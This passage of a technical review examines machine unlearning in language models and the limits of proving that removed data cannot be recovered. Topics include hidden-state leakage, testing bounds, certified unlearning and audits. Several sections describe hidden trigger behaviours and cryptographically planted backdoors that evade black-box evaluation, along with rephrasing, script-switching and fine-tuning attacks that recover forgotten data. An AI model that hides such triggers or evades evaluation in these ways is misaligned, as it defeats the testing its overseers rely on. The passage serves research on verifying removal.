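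How well an unlearning method does can also depend on the classifier. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (2026), by some of the leak@k researchers, used a classifier that writes text. It attached a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to each earlier layer, trained each copy on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year a stag party took place, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the copy attached to an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. RMU, which had done well against linear classifiers in earlier work, leaked a lot under this test.

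Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that such a gap is possible. The output layer gives every token a score, and the token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, the probabilities stay the same. The activations can then hold information about the answer along that direction without ever affecting the next token.

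The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The copy learned from forget-set questions, so it may have picked up patterns that help with the held-out ones, and the main results include no retrained model to show how much they help. The same researchers propose training a model against such copies, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained theirs against an adversary. On TOFU, this training lowered leakage within 64 samples only to 73.7 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent for NPO. After brief fine-tuning on forget-set data, the two methods scored the same.

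### A bound on memorised tokens

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) presents PINT, an unlearning method that does not require choosing a classifier. PINT reduces the statistical dependence between the final-layer activations and the next token of the forget-set text. If the two were completely independent, the activations would not help any classifier predict the token.

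They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For *m* positions in the text,

HSIC = tr(*KHLH*) / *m*².

Here *K* holds the similarity between the activations at each pair of positions, *L* holds 1 where two positions have the same next token and 0 elsewhere, *H* subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. With PINT's kernels, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the next token are completely independent.

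The theorem concerns exact memorisation (EM), the share of forget-set positions at which the model's most probable token is the true next one. A model gets some tokens right without having memorised anything, because words such as "was" and "a" are common. The theorem subtracts the share it would get right if someone drew the true tokens at random from the forget set, which is about 1 per cent on TOFU:

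EM − EM by guessing ≤ *C* √HSIC.

The factor *C* is small when similar activations lead to the same prediction. *C* depends on the model, so lowering HSIC lowers the bound only if *C* doesn't rise enough to offset this. In the experiments, *C* never rose that much.

PINT did well in ordinary tests. It lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 per cent, close to guessing, and its general-knowledge score by 0.2 points. In another test, models had to forget the occupations of some invented people but remember what those people had studied. Both PINT and RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on fields of study fell from 99 to 19 per cent with RMU and only to 97 per cent with PINT. Shkabrii and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the retain set, so that training would not teach them the forgotten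 text. The classifiers recovered fewer forgotten tokens from the activations of models treated with PINT than with any other method tested.

The bound covers very little of what an attacker could try. It applies only to the forget set's own prefixes, meaning the exact text before each token to be forgotten, so it doesn't cover paraphrases or translations, which produce different activations. It also concerns only the most probable token, so it doesn't limit what repeated sampling might reveal. Because it is an average over positions, it could be low even if the model has fully memorised a phone number.

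An evaluator can measure exact memorisation directly by running the model once over the forget set, so the bound gives no further assurance for those prefixes. It is more useful for explaining why lowering HSIC should make a model forget the text.

The same proof works for any classifier on these activations, but each has its own *C*. If every prefix produces different activations, a lookup table that pairs each set of activations with its next token would always be right, and its *C* would be so large that the bound would not rule this out. A useful guarantee therefore requires setting a limit in advance on how complex the attacker's classifier can be. The proof then covers every classifier within that limit, including those nobody has trained, but not more complex ones.

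## Which limits of testing have been proved?

Suppose an evaluator sends an unlearned model a million prompts, and no reply names Norvane as Ana Keller's employer. For any prompt *x* outside the million, there could be a second model that answers "Norvane" to *x* and gives the same replies as the first to every other prompt. The evaluator would have recorded the same million replies from either model. Without some assumption about the model, the results therefore can't prove that it won't reveal Keller's employer in reply to *x*.

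Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't help. The two models give identical replies until the evaluator sends *x*, so an evaluator who never sends *x* to the clean model won't send it to the leaking one either.

The limited size of a real network isn't enough to rule out a leak on a single prompt. Singling out one prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1,500 bits when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and a model with a billion 16-bit weights stores 16 billion bits.

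### How many tests would be enough?

Without assumptions, the evaluator has to test every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lower bound, without proof: a procedure that only queries the model and never wrongly passes one needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. The bound follows from the two models above, because any procedure that passes the clean model without trying *x* also passes the leaking one.

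Accepting a small risk of error hardly lowers the cost. Suppose the evaluator wants to pass a clean model at least 95 per cent of the time, and a model with one leaking prompt at most 5 per cent of the time. If the leak sits at a random place among *N* prompts, *n* queries find it with a probability of at most *n*/*N*. The leaking model therefore passes with a probability of at least 0.95 − *n*/*N*, and bringing that down to 0.05 takes 0.9*N* queries. (Random sampling can still limit the average leak rate, because one leaking prompt among so many barely changes the average.)

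A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to try, and even three-token prompts are too many. Reisizadeh and colleagues reported a speed of 80,000 answers in ten minutes for a small model. At that speed, generating one answer to every one-token prompt would take four minutes, to every two-token prompt 89 days, and to every three-token prompt about 7,800 years.

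Most of these prompts are gibberish, and leaving them out greatly reduces the total but still leaves too many to test. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible texts by assuming that only a limited number of tokens can sensibly follow any given text. If that number were ten, there would be 32,000 × 10⁹⁹, or about 3 × 10¹⁰³, plausible prompts of 100 tokens. Attackers also have no reason to write plausible text. The strings that optimisers find are often gibberish, and irrelevant Hindi text restored most of the ELM model's lost accuracy.

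### Is the question undecidable?

Some writers make the stronger claim that no algorithm could settle such questions. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "prints the word Norvane for some input". If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

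The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program will print "Norvane". For any program *P*, they could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and then prints "Norvane". The new program prints the word if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether *P* finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

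*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial alignment property of a "Turing-complete AGI", meaning a system that could run any program given enough time and memory. A language model with a fixed context length and finite precision is not such a system. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't run forever before choosing one.

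The number of texts that fit in a language model's context is also finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context of *K* tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one, with on the order of *T*ᴷ states. An algorithm could go through every prompt that fits, calculate the exact probability of each possible answer up to a given length, and report whether any prompt produces "Norvane" more than once in a thousand answers. The question is therefore decidable in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

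Rice's theorem would allow a proof even without these limits. It rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that particular cases may still be decidable. For example, Dijkstra's proof about halving and subtracting covered infinitely many inputs but only one program.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this kind of theorem to output filters. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Such a filter is easy to write for a rule like "never print the word Norvane", but none exists for a rule that forbids any program that would do harm when run.

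If output length is limited, however, the forbidden outputs form a finite list, so a perfect filter exists for any rule, though it may be hard to find. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error. They also note that models with unlimited context or external memory can, in idealised form, run any program. An agent that reads and writes files without limit is therefore closer to the theorem's setting than a chat model is, but to apply the theorem, one would still have to show which outputs the agent can produce.

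### What an exact answer can cost

Algorithms can do better than trying every input in turn by using the network's structure, and complexity theory gives some idea of how much better. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which are transformers that read a whole input and return one result. They asked whether any input makes a given encoder return "yes", much as an evaluator asks whether any prompt makes a model reveal removed data.

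For inputs of any length, the problem is undecidable for some idealised encoders, including ones whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input. Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable, and it is NP-complete if the length counts towards the size of the problem. Checking a suggested input is then quick, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. Storing numbers in a fixed number of bits also makes the problem decidable, but in the worst case the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

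*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses a different simplified transformer, with fixed precision and inputs of any length. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input can require memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. The same is true of deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs, which resembles checking whether an unlearned model ever behaves differently from a retrained one.

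Short tests can miss every input that a transformer accepts. In one example, the transformer accepts only inputs that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each number. It only has to check that each number is one more than the last and that neighbouring letters are allowed together. The 16 numbers take up 96 symbols, so an evaluator who tried every input of up to 95 symbols would see only rejections. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the length of the shortest accepted input, and a more elaborate construction makes this length grow doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer.

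These limits are worst-case results for simplified models. They rule out a fast method that works for every transformer of the kind studied, but a particular chat model could be much easier to check.

### When the triggering context is rare in testing

Evaluators usually want to know how often a model will fail in use, a more modest question than whether any prompt can extract the removed data. In a February 2026 preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava derives limits on how accurately they can estimate this failure rate. The theorems concern a model that behaves differently on some set of prompts, called the trigger set, which need not have been deliberately planted. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly in dry weather and then sell in a snowy region.

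Let *t* be the share of test prompts in the trigger set and *u* the share of users' prompts in it (Srivastava writes ε and δ). Let *L* be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between prompts inside and outside the set. A passive evaluator draws *n* test prompts at random and estimates the harm in deployment. For some model, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(*uL*/4) × (1 − *t*)ⁿ.

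The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically outside the trigger set. All *n* prompts miss the set with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ, and in that case the evaluator can't tell which model is being tested. The two models' true levels of harm differ by at least *uL*. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half that difference, and such an evaluator will be on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of a quarter.

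Suppose an unlearned model always names Norvane when someone asks in Hindi script and never otherwise, so *L* is 1. That script appears in one in 10,000 test prompts, but in one in ten prompts sent to a service with many Indian users. The model's leak rate in that service is then 10 per cent, compared with zero for a properly cleaned model.

| Tests (*n*) | Expected tests in Hindi script (*nt*) | Probability that all tests miss it | Minimum expected error |
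|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.1 points |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0001 points |

The bound depends on the number of tests mainly through *nt*, the expected number of test prompts in the trigger set. When *nt* is well below 1, the evaluator has probably tried no prompts from that set. When it reaches 3, the chance of having tried at least one is 95 per cent, as in the 3/*n* rule for clean runs.

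An adaptive evaluator chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava uses a trigger set with no pattern, in which each prompt has the same chance *t* of belonging, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The expected error is then at least

(*tL*/4) × (1 − *nt*).

This result is much weaker, because its bound contains *t* where the passive bound contains *u*. A set without a pattern is on average as rare among users' prompts as among test prompts, so the model's true leak rate is also tiny. With 1,000 tests and *t* at one in 10,000, the minimum error is 0.002 percentage points, about a thousandth of the passive figure. Once *nt* reaches 1, the bound drops to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a resourceful evaluator would miss a leak affecting a tenth of users' prompts, such as the one in the example, which anyone who thought to ask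 in Hindi script would find at once.

The adaptive theorem also holds only if users' prompts are spread over far more possibilities than the evaluator can try, an assumption the paper leaves out. If every user sent the same prompt, an evaluator could test that prompt and know the risk exactly.

The paper has other errors. Both theorems assume that the safe and unsafe models respond completely differently inside the trigger set. An extension to partial differences gives an adaptive bound of zero in the case where Srivastava claims it matches the main theorem. In a later proof, Srivastava notices that the stated number of samples is too small and corrects it partway through. These errors don't affect the passive bound, which follows from a short, standard argument.

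Srivastava can obtain a large gap between testing and use against adaptive evaluators only by assuming that someone deliberately hides the trigger behind a cryptographic secret. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers can contain deliberately hidden behaviours that no efficient test can find, in some cases even with access to the weights.

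### Are ordinary unlearned models bad cases?

All these proofs construct a model, or a family of models, that defeats the tests. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. To make a model unlearn Ana Keller's employer, a developer adjusts many weights at once using ordinary text. There is no obvious reason for this to leave leaks scattered across unrelated prompts.

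The leaks that researchers have found in unlearned models mostly follow patterns, such as appearing when a question is rephrased or written in a different script. Many are also preceded by small rises in probability that an optimiser can follow. Srivastava's unsafe model gives no such signs, because it behaves exactly like the safe model outside the trigger set.

However, this evidence is biased because it includes only leaks that searches could find. All of those studies would almost certainly have missed a leak on one isolated prompt with no change in probability nearby, so their results can't show how common such leaks are.

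The mismatch behind the passive bound is more plausible. It only requires a kind of prompt that is rare in the tests and common among some users, and the model that Lizzo and Heck unlearned in English failed on such prompts. Catching these failures with more random tests of the same sort takes many tests. Testing each script separately takes far fewer, but the evaluator first has to think of varying the script.

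### Assumptions that let tests prove more

The simplest way to prove something by testing is to narrow the claim. If a service accepts only 50 fixed questions about 400 people, there are 20,000 possible prompts. With greedy decoding, an evaluator can try them all in a few minutes and prove that none makes the model state a removed fact. The proof covers only attackers who are limited to that service, and it no longer holds if the service starts accepting free text.

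**Smoothness** would let one test cover many prompts. Language models turn tokens into lists of numbers, so the distance between two prompts can be measured, and a Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change over a given distance. Suppose moving a prompt by a distance *r* changes its leak probability by at most 2*r*. If a tested prompt leaks 0.1 per cent of the time, every prompt within a distance of 0.002 leaks at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

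Useful bounds of this kind are hard to get for language models. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the bounds become looser with every layer. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the whole network could magnify it about four billion times. Forcing a model to be smoother during training stops it from focusing sharply on particular tokens, as many tasks require. Angell and colleagues' finding that harmless rewording can have a large effect is also discouraging. Even if one token could stand for 100 similar ones, there would still be 320¹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁵⁰) prompts of 100 tokens to test.

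**Known structure** can help much more. The 100,000 prompts about Ana Keller's employer combine five choices of wording, with ten options for each. Suppose each option changes the logarithm of the leak probability by a fixed amount, whatever the other four choices are. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can then determine the leak probability of all 100,000 prompts from 46 tests. These are one starting prompt and 45 others that each change one of its choices. But these tests can't confirm the assumption that the effects are fixed, because none of them changes two choices at once.

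An auditor who knows nothing about a model's structure may gain nothing by choosing questions carefully. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that can change its model while still giving the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, no method of choosing the questions is better than choosing them at random.

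Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing a language model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states and a weight on each move between them. If the model's outputs were close enough to those of a known automaton, an evaluator could analyse the automaton instead. The comparison requires a number of samples roughly proportional to *k*/log *k*, where *k* is the number of strings up to some cutoff length. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a cutoff of only three tokens, that is about a trillion samples, ignoring constant factors.

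The paper's theorem is also too strong. It implies that the method can distinguish a distance just below the tolerance from one just above it, which no finite sample can do reliably. A model that is close on average could still leak the removed data on rare occasions. The paper derives the link to automata for a one-layer transformer and does not test the method on a real transformer.

Access to the weights lets a tester distinguish between models that fit the same replies, because the weights determine a model's probabilities for every prompt. They contain all the information needed to find a leak, but the answer still has to be computed. The theorem about linear classifiers shows how one calculation can cover many cases. Checking that two averages are equal rules out an advantage in expected loss for infinitely many classifiers, without training any of them.

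Srivastava also gives a theorem about access to internals, but it is a poor guide to how much that access helps. It assumes an activation classifier that detects the trigger with known accuracy, and a supply of prompts from real use. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, both on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it, estimating the harm to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.5 million samples from testing and another 1.5 million from use. An evaluator who has prompts from real use could instead run the model on them and count the leaks. By the inequality Srivastava uses, that takes about 18,000 samples for the same precision and confidence, and no access to the weights.

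An evaluator with access to the unlearning procedure can test the procedure itself instead of one finished model. In its simplest form, certified unlearning promises that no outcome is more than e^epsilon times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or vice versa. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a statistical test that gives a lower bound on epsilon. For methods without a certificate, the bound often exceeded 50 to 60, and e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, so any promise of a small epsilon for those methods would be false. Certified methods produced very small lower bounds, which are consistent with their guarantees but can't prove them, because a weak audit of a bad method would also produce a small bound.

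## Which guarantees of removal can be proved today?

Suppose the developer deletes every document that states Ana Keller's employer and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The result is the retrained model itself, so the developer can conclude without running any prompts that recovery is zero for every strategy, including ones nobody has invented.

All the proofs of removal that work today are about the procedure that produced the model. They show that the removed data had little or no influence on the model.

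### Training without the data

The guarantee from retraining holds only if the developer finds every copy of the removed data and the old model doesn't influence the new one. If ten websites carry the same article and the forget set contains only nine of the copies, the new model can still learn the article's facts from the tenth. Developers also often train on text that earlier models generated, and a model trained on the forget set may have repeated those facts in text that the developer keeps.

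SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the computation needed for exact retraining. As Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, the developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines the results. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves a copy of the model after each. Retraining can then restart from the last copy saved before the document was added.

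With 20 shards, deleting one document takes at most a twentieth of the work of full retraining. This advantage shrinks quickly when a request covers several documents. Ten documents placed at random fall in about 8 of the 20 shards (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)), so the developer has to retrain about 40 per cent of the system. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models because their ability depends so much on the amount of training text. Some later versions keep one shared model and shard only the small modules added to it. The proof then covers the modules' training data but not the shared model's.

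A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter it out before training. *Deep Ignorance* did this for text about biological threats, using a list of terms to find potentially relevant documents and a classifier to choose which of them to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By comparison, ten retain-set examples were enough to undo most of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B.

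The proof for a filtered model covers only the documents the filter removed. If 100,000 documents discuss a topic and the filter catches 99 per cent of them, the model still trains on 1,000. It may also infer some of the missing facts from harmless documents. Its resistance to fine-tuning has therefore been tested rather than proved, although the evidence is unusually strong. The researchers also found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. This is information injection rather than recovery, but it still matters to a developer worried about weapons.

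### A bound on every strategy

Certified unlearning allows the developer to start from the existing model, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee. Let *U* be the model that the unlearning procedure produces and *R* the retrained model, both of them partly random. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R* is in *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *U* and *R* swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, and retraining has zero for both.

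This definition never mentions attackers, but a short argument extends it to all of them. Take any elicitation strategy *s*, and suppose that it leaves nothing to chance. It then either extracts the fact from a given model or fails to, so the models on which it succeeds form a set. Putting that set in place of *S* gives

*A*(*s*, *U*) ≤ e^ε × *A*(*s*, *R*) + δ,

where *A* is the strategy's chance of success, as in the definition of recovery. If the strategy does involve chance, for example because it samples answers, the inequality holds for each way its random choices could turn out, and so it holds for the average. Statisticians call this the post-processing property. The strategy may use fine-tuning, classifiers or unlimited computing power, since all of these only process the model that the attacker was given.

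Suppose the removed fact is a six-digit code, which an attacker with the retrained model could only guess, with a chance of one in a million. If ε is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁵, the chance of getting it from the unlearned model is at most

2.718 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000013,

or about 1.3 in 100,000. Most of this comes from δ. An attacker who makes 1,000 different guesses has a baseline of 0.1 per cent, and the limit becomes about 0.27 per cent. The attacker doesn't gain another δ with each guess, because the whole series counts as one strategy.

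The same certificate is much weaker for facts that are easier to guess. If a strategy succeeds 27 per cent of the time on the retrained model, ε = 1 allows it to succeed 73 per cent of the time on the unlearned one, a recovery of 46 percentage points. Ignoring δ, this is the largest gap that ε = 1 allows, because at higher baselines the swapped inequality, applied to the chance of failure, is tighter. A certificate with ε = 1 therefore protects a code or a phone number well, but gives much poorer protection to the answer to a yes-or-no question.

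The bound also assumes that the attacker has nothing else derived from the forget set. Someone who downloaded the original weights before the deletion can use those instead. Even limited access to the old model can help an attacker, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* cites work that reconstructs deleted examples by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

Researchers also disagree about what *R* should be. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, distinguish two kinds of definition. Some use a model retrained in the ordinary way without the forget set. Others take such a model and then run the unlearning procedure on it with nothing to delete. Neither reference model has seen the forget set, so the inequality limits what the deleted data can add under both definitions. But the second kind of reference model may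 be a poor one. For example, a procedure that replaced every model's parameters with zeros would satisfy the second definition perfectly.

The certificate limits recovery relative to *R*, so it doesn't directly show how much of a topic an attacker could restore by changing the weights. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a separate bound on that amount and extend it to models produced by certified unlearning.

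### Correcting the weights with a Newton step

The hard part is to find an unlearning procedure with a small ε and δ that still leaves a useful model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that the trained weights lie at the lowest point of the training loss. Removing an example moves that lowest point, and calculus can estimate where it goes. If *w* is the trained model, *g* the slope of the deleted example's loss at *w*, and *H* the curvature of the remaining loss, the corrected model is

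*w* + *H*⁻¹*g*.

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows how this works. Its training data are nine 2s and one 12, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances from *w* to the data. The best *w* is the average, 3. Deleting the 12 means adding to *w* the slope of the 12's loss, 2 × (3 − 12) = −18, divided by the curvature of the rest of the loss, 2 × 9 = 18. The corrected weight is 3 − 18/18 = 2, exactly the average of the nine remaining numbers.

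The answer is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, such as the one for logistic regression, the step lands only near the new lowest point, and the small remaining error could reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random term to the loss before training. The errors from successive deletions add up, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

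The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and at least a certain curvature everywhere. Logistic regression meets this condition if the developer adds a penalty for large weights. A heavier penalty reduces the error that needs hiding but can make the model less accurate. Neural networks do not meet the condition, so researchers have mostly used the method for a final linear layer on top of a network that never saw the deleted data. Benarroch and colleagues also point out that the correction is exact only if training has reached the lowest point, and that the certificate may guarantee nothing useful if training stopped well short of it.

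Their own method also needs a convex loss, but it adjusts the noise to the example being deleted. During training, it records how much each example influenced the weights. Deleting an example with little influence requires little noise. In their experiments, which used a linear model on top of a fixed image network, the noise needed for the same certificate varied by about a factor of ten between examples. The amount of noise reveals a little about the deleted example, and they calculate that leakage separately.

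### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) does not require a convex loss. It first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that the weight vector's length is at most *C*₀. It then takes *T* training steps on the retain set, each time limiting the gradient's length to *C*₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every weight. The developer can then train normally on the retain set, because further processing that does not use the forget set cannot weaken the certificate.

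To see why this works, imagine running the procedure on two models, the original and one trained without the forget set. After the shrinking, their weights are at most 2*C*₀ apart. With a learning rate of γ, the limited gradients can push them apart by at most another 2γ*C*₁ per step. The noise only has to be large enough to hide a difference of this known size. In the simplest version, a noise variance of

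σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (*C*₀ + *C*₁γ*T*)² / (ε²*T*)

is enough. Taking more steps spreads the noise out, but it also gives the gradients more time to push the models apart. The variance is lowest when *T* = *C*₀/(γ*C*₁).

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on a network with about 20,000 parameters, trained to sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. They deleted a random tenth of the training images. The table shows how many passes through the data each approach needed to reach a given accuracy.

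| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Adding all the noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving falls from 44 to 23 per cent as the target accuracy rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may be better for a developer with enough computing power.

In one run that the paper shows in detail, the noisy steps reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero before ordinary training restored it. The paper takes the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived the noise. Some may have, but the paper's theorem limits how much. The theorem holds for any method of training the original model, including one that returns all zeros when given only the retain set. The noise therefore has to make the original model hard to distinguish from a blank one. With ε at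 1, if starting from the original model reaches 40 per cent accuracy in ten passes almost every time, taking the same steps from all zeros must do so at least 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the time. At this setting, the method protects the forget set by hiding most of what the original training put into the weights, including what the developer wanted to keep.

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test, in which only the last three layers were trained on the private data and the rest of the network was trained on public images. Noisy fine-tuning needed 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining, to reach 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes.

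The problem is worse for larger models because the method adds noise to each weight separately, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. A language model with a billion weights has 50,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network, so with the same settings the noise would be about 224 times as long. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limitation and did not test a language model. As in the test with public images, a developer could freeze a language model trained on public text and certify only a small module trained on private data. The certificate would then cover only deletions from the private data.

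### Privacy for each training sequence

A developer can also prepare for deletion requests by training with differential privacy, which limits how much each training example can change the weights and adds noise at every step. This guarantees that the distribution of models would be nearly the same if any one example had been missing, with "nearly" defined by the same ε and δ as before. If someone later asks to delete that example, the developer can leave the model unchanged, because the inequality for certified unlearning already holds.

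Google trained VaultGemma in this way from the start. The language model has one billion parameters and was released in September 2025. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and applies to any one sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google, private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee is for one sequence, but a fact often appears in many. Suppose ten sequences contain the six-digit code. To compare the trained model with one that saw none of them, remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal multiplies the previous limit by e^ε and adds δ, so after *k* removals the attacker's chance of success is at most

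e^(*k*ε) × baseline + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)).

For a baseline of one in a million, the limits are as follows.

| Sequences with the code | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | VaultGemma's ε and δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 15% | no limit |
| 12 | no limit | no limit |

With ten sequences, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the added term alone is 0.13. Many textbooks use a simpler formula, *k* × e^((*k*−1)ε) × δ, which gives 0.8. The version that Koloskova and colleagues quote gives 2.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Even the exact sum leaves a bound of 15 per cent for a code that an attacker would otherwise guess once in a million attempts. The actual chance of a leak may be lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out 15 per cent. Google warns that VaultGemma can generally provide information that many of its training sequences contain.

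Certified unlearning avoids this growth because its ε and δ apply to the whole forget set at once. If the developer finds all ten sequences, the limit stays at 1.3 in 100,000. But the developer has to do some work for every request and know where the fact appears.

### Can the finished model show how it was made?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the developer followed the procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining the new weights can't confirm this, because different data can lead to the same model. Training proceeds in small batches, and each step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. A batch of two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 therefore produces the same step as a batch of two examples with gradients of 4.

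A full record of training, with the batch and the saved weights for every step, does not prove that a developer retrained without a deleted document. An inspector can repeat each step, but has to tolerate small numerical differences between computers. A developer who never retrained could therefore replace each batch in the old record that contained the document with another that has nearly the same effect on the weights. The record would then appear to describe training without the document, although the model's weights had not changed. Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist under realistic assumptions and find them for standard models and data sets.

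Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that this invalidates methods that judge success by how close the weights are to those of a retrained model. Their argument does not undermine a definition based on the distribution of models that a procedure produces, because honest retraining uses batches chosen at random, which would almost never be the ones needed to reproduce the old weights. But that distribution cannot be determined from a single model, so they say that even a certified method needs a check that the developer really ran it.

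Conversely, the same data can lead to different models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study developers who train in stages, as most developers of language models do, and then unlearn using only the forget set. NPO and SimNPO work this way in their basic form, as does gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set.

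A one-weight model again shows the difficulty. Suppose the forget set is a single number *y* and the loss is (*w* − *y*)². Each step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes *w* to *w* + 2η(*w* − *y*), so the gap between two models with different starting weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, the gap is 117 times as large after 50 steps. If the two models were trained on the same data in different orders, they can't both end up close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with more weights than training examples.

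They then tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four training stages, but the stage to be unlearned, which trained it to refuse unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of NPO lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 3.4 when that stage came third, but by only 0.7 when it came last. The experiments did not measure each model's distance from a retrained one, but they do show that the effect of unlearning depends on the training history, which someone who downloads the model usually doesn't know. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, so their result does not contradict the certificates for noisy fine-tuning.

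### Auditing the procedure

The test in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* gets its lower bound on ε by running the developer's procedure many times. The auditor divides the candidate data into batches, secretly picks half of them at random, trains a model on the chosen batches and the retain set, and runs the unlearning procedure to delete the chosen batches. A separate program then guesses from the unlearned model which batches were used. If the guesses are right more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

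This audit gave a lower bound of 142.5 on the ε of a method similar to the Newton step, applied to an image classifier. The method's proof covers convex losses, so it did not apply to the classifier, which was a neural network. The audit is useful for catching cases where a proof is applied to a model it doesn't cover.

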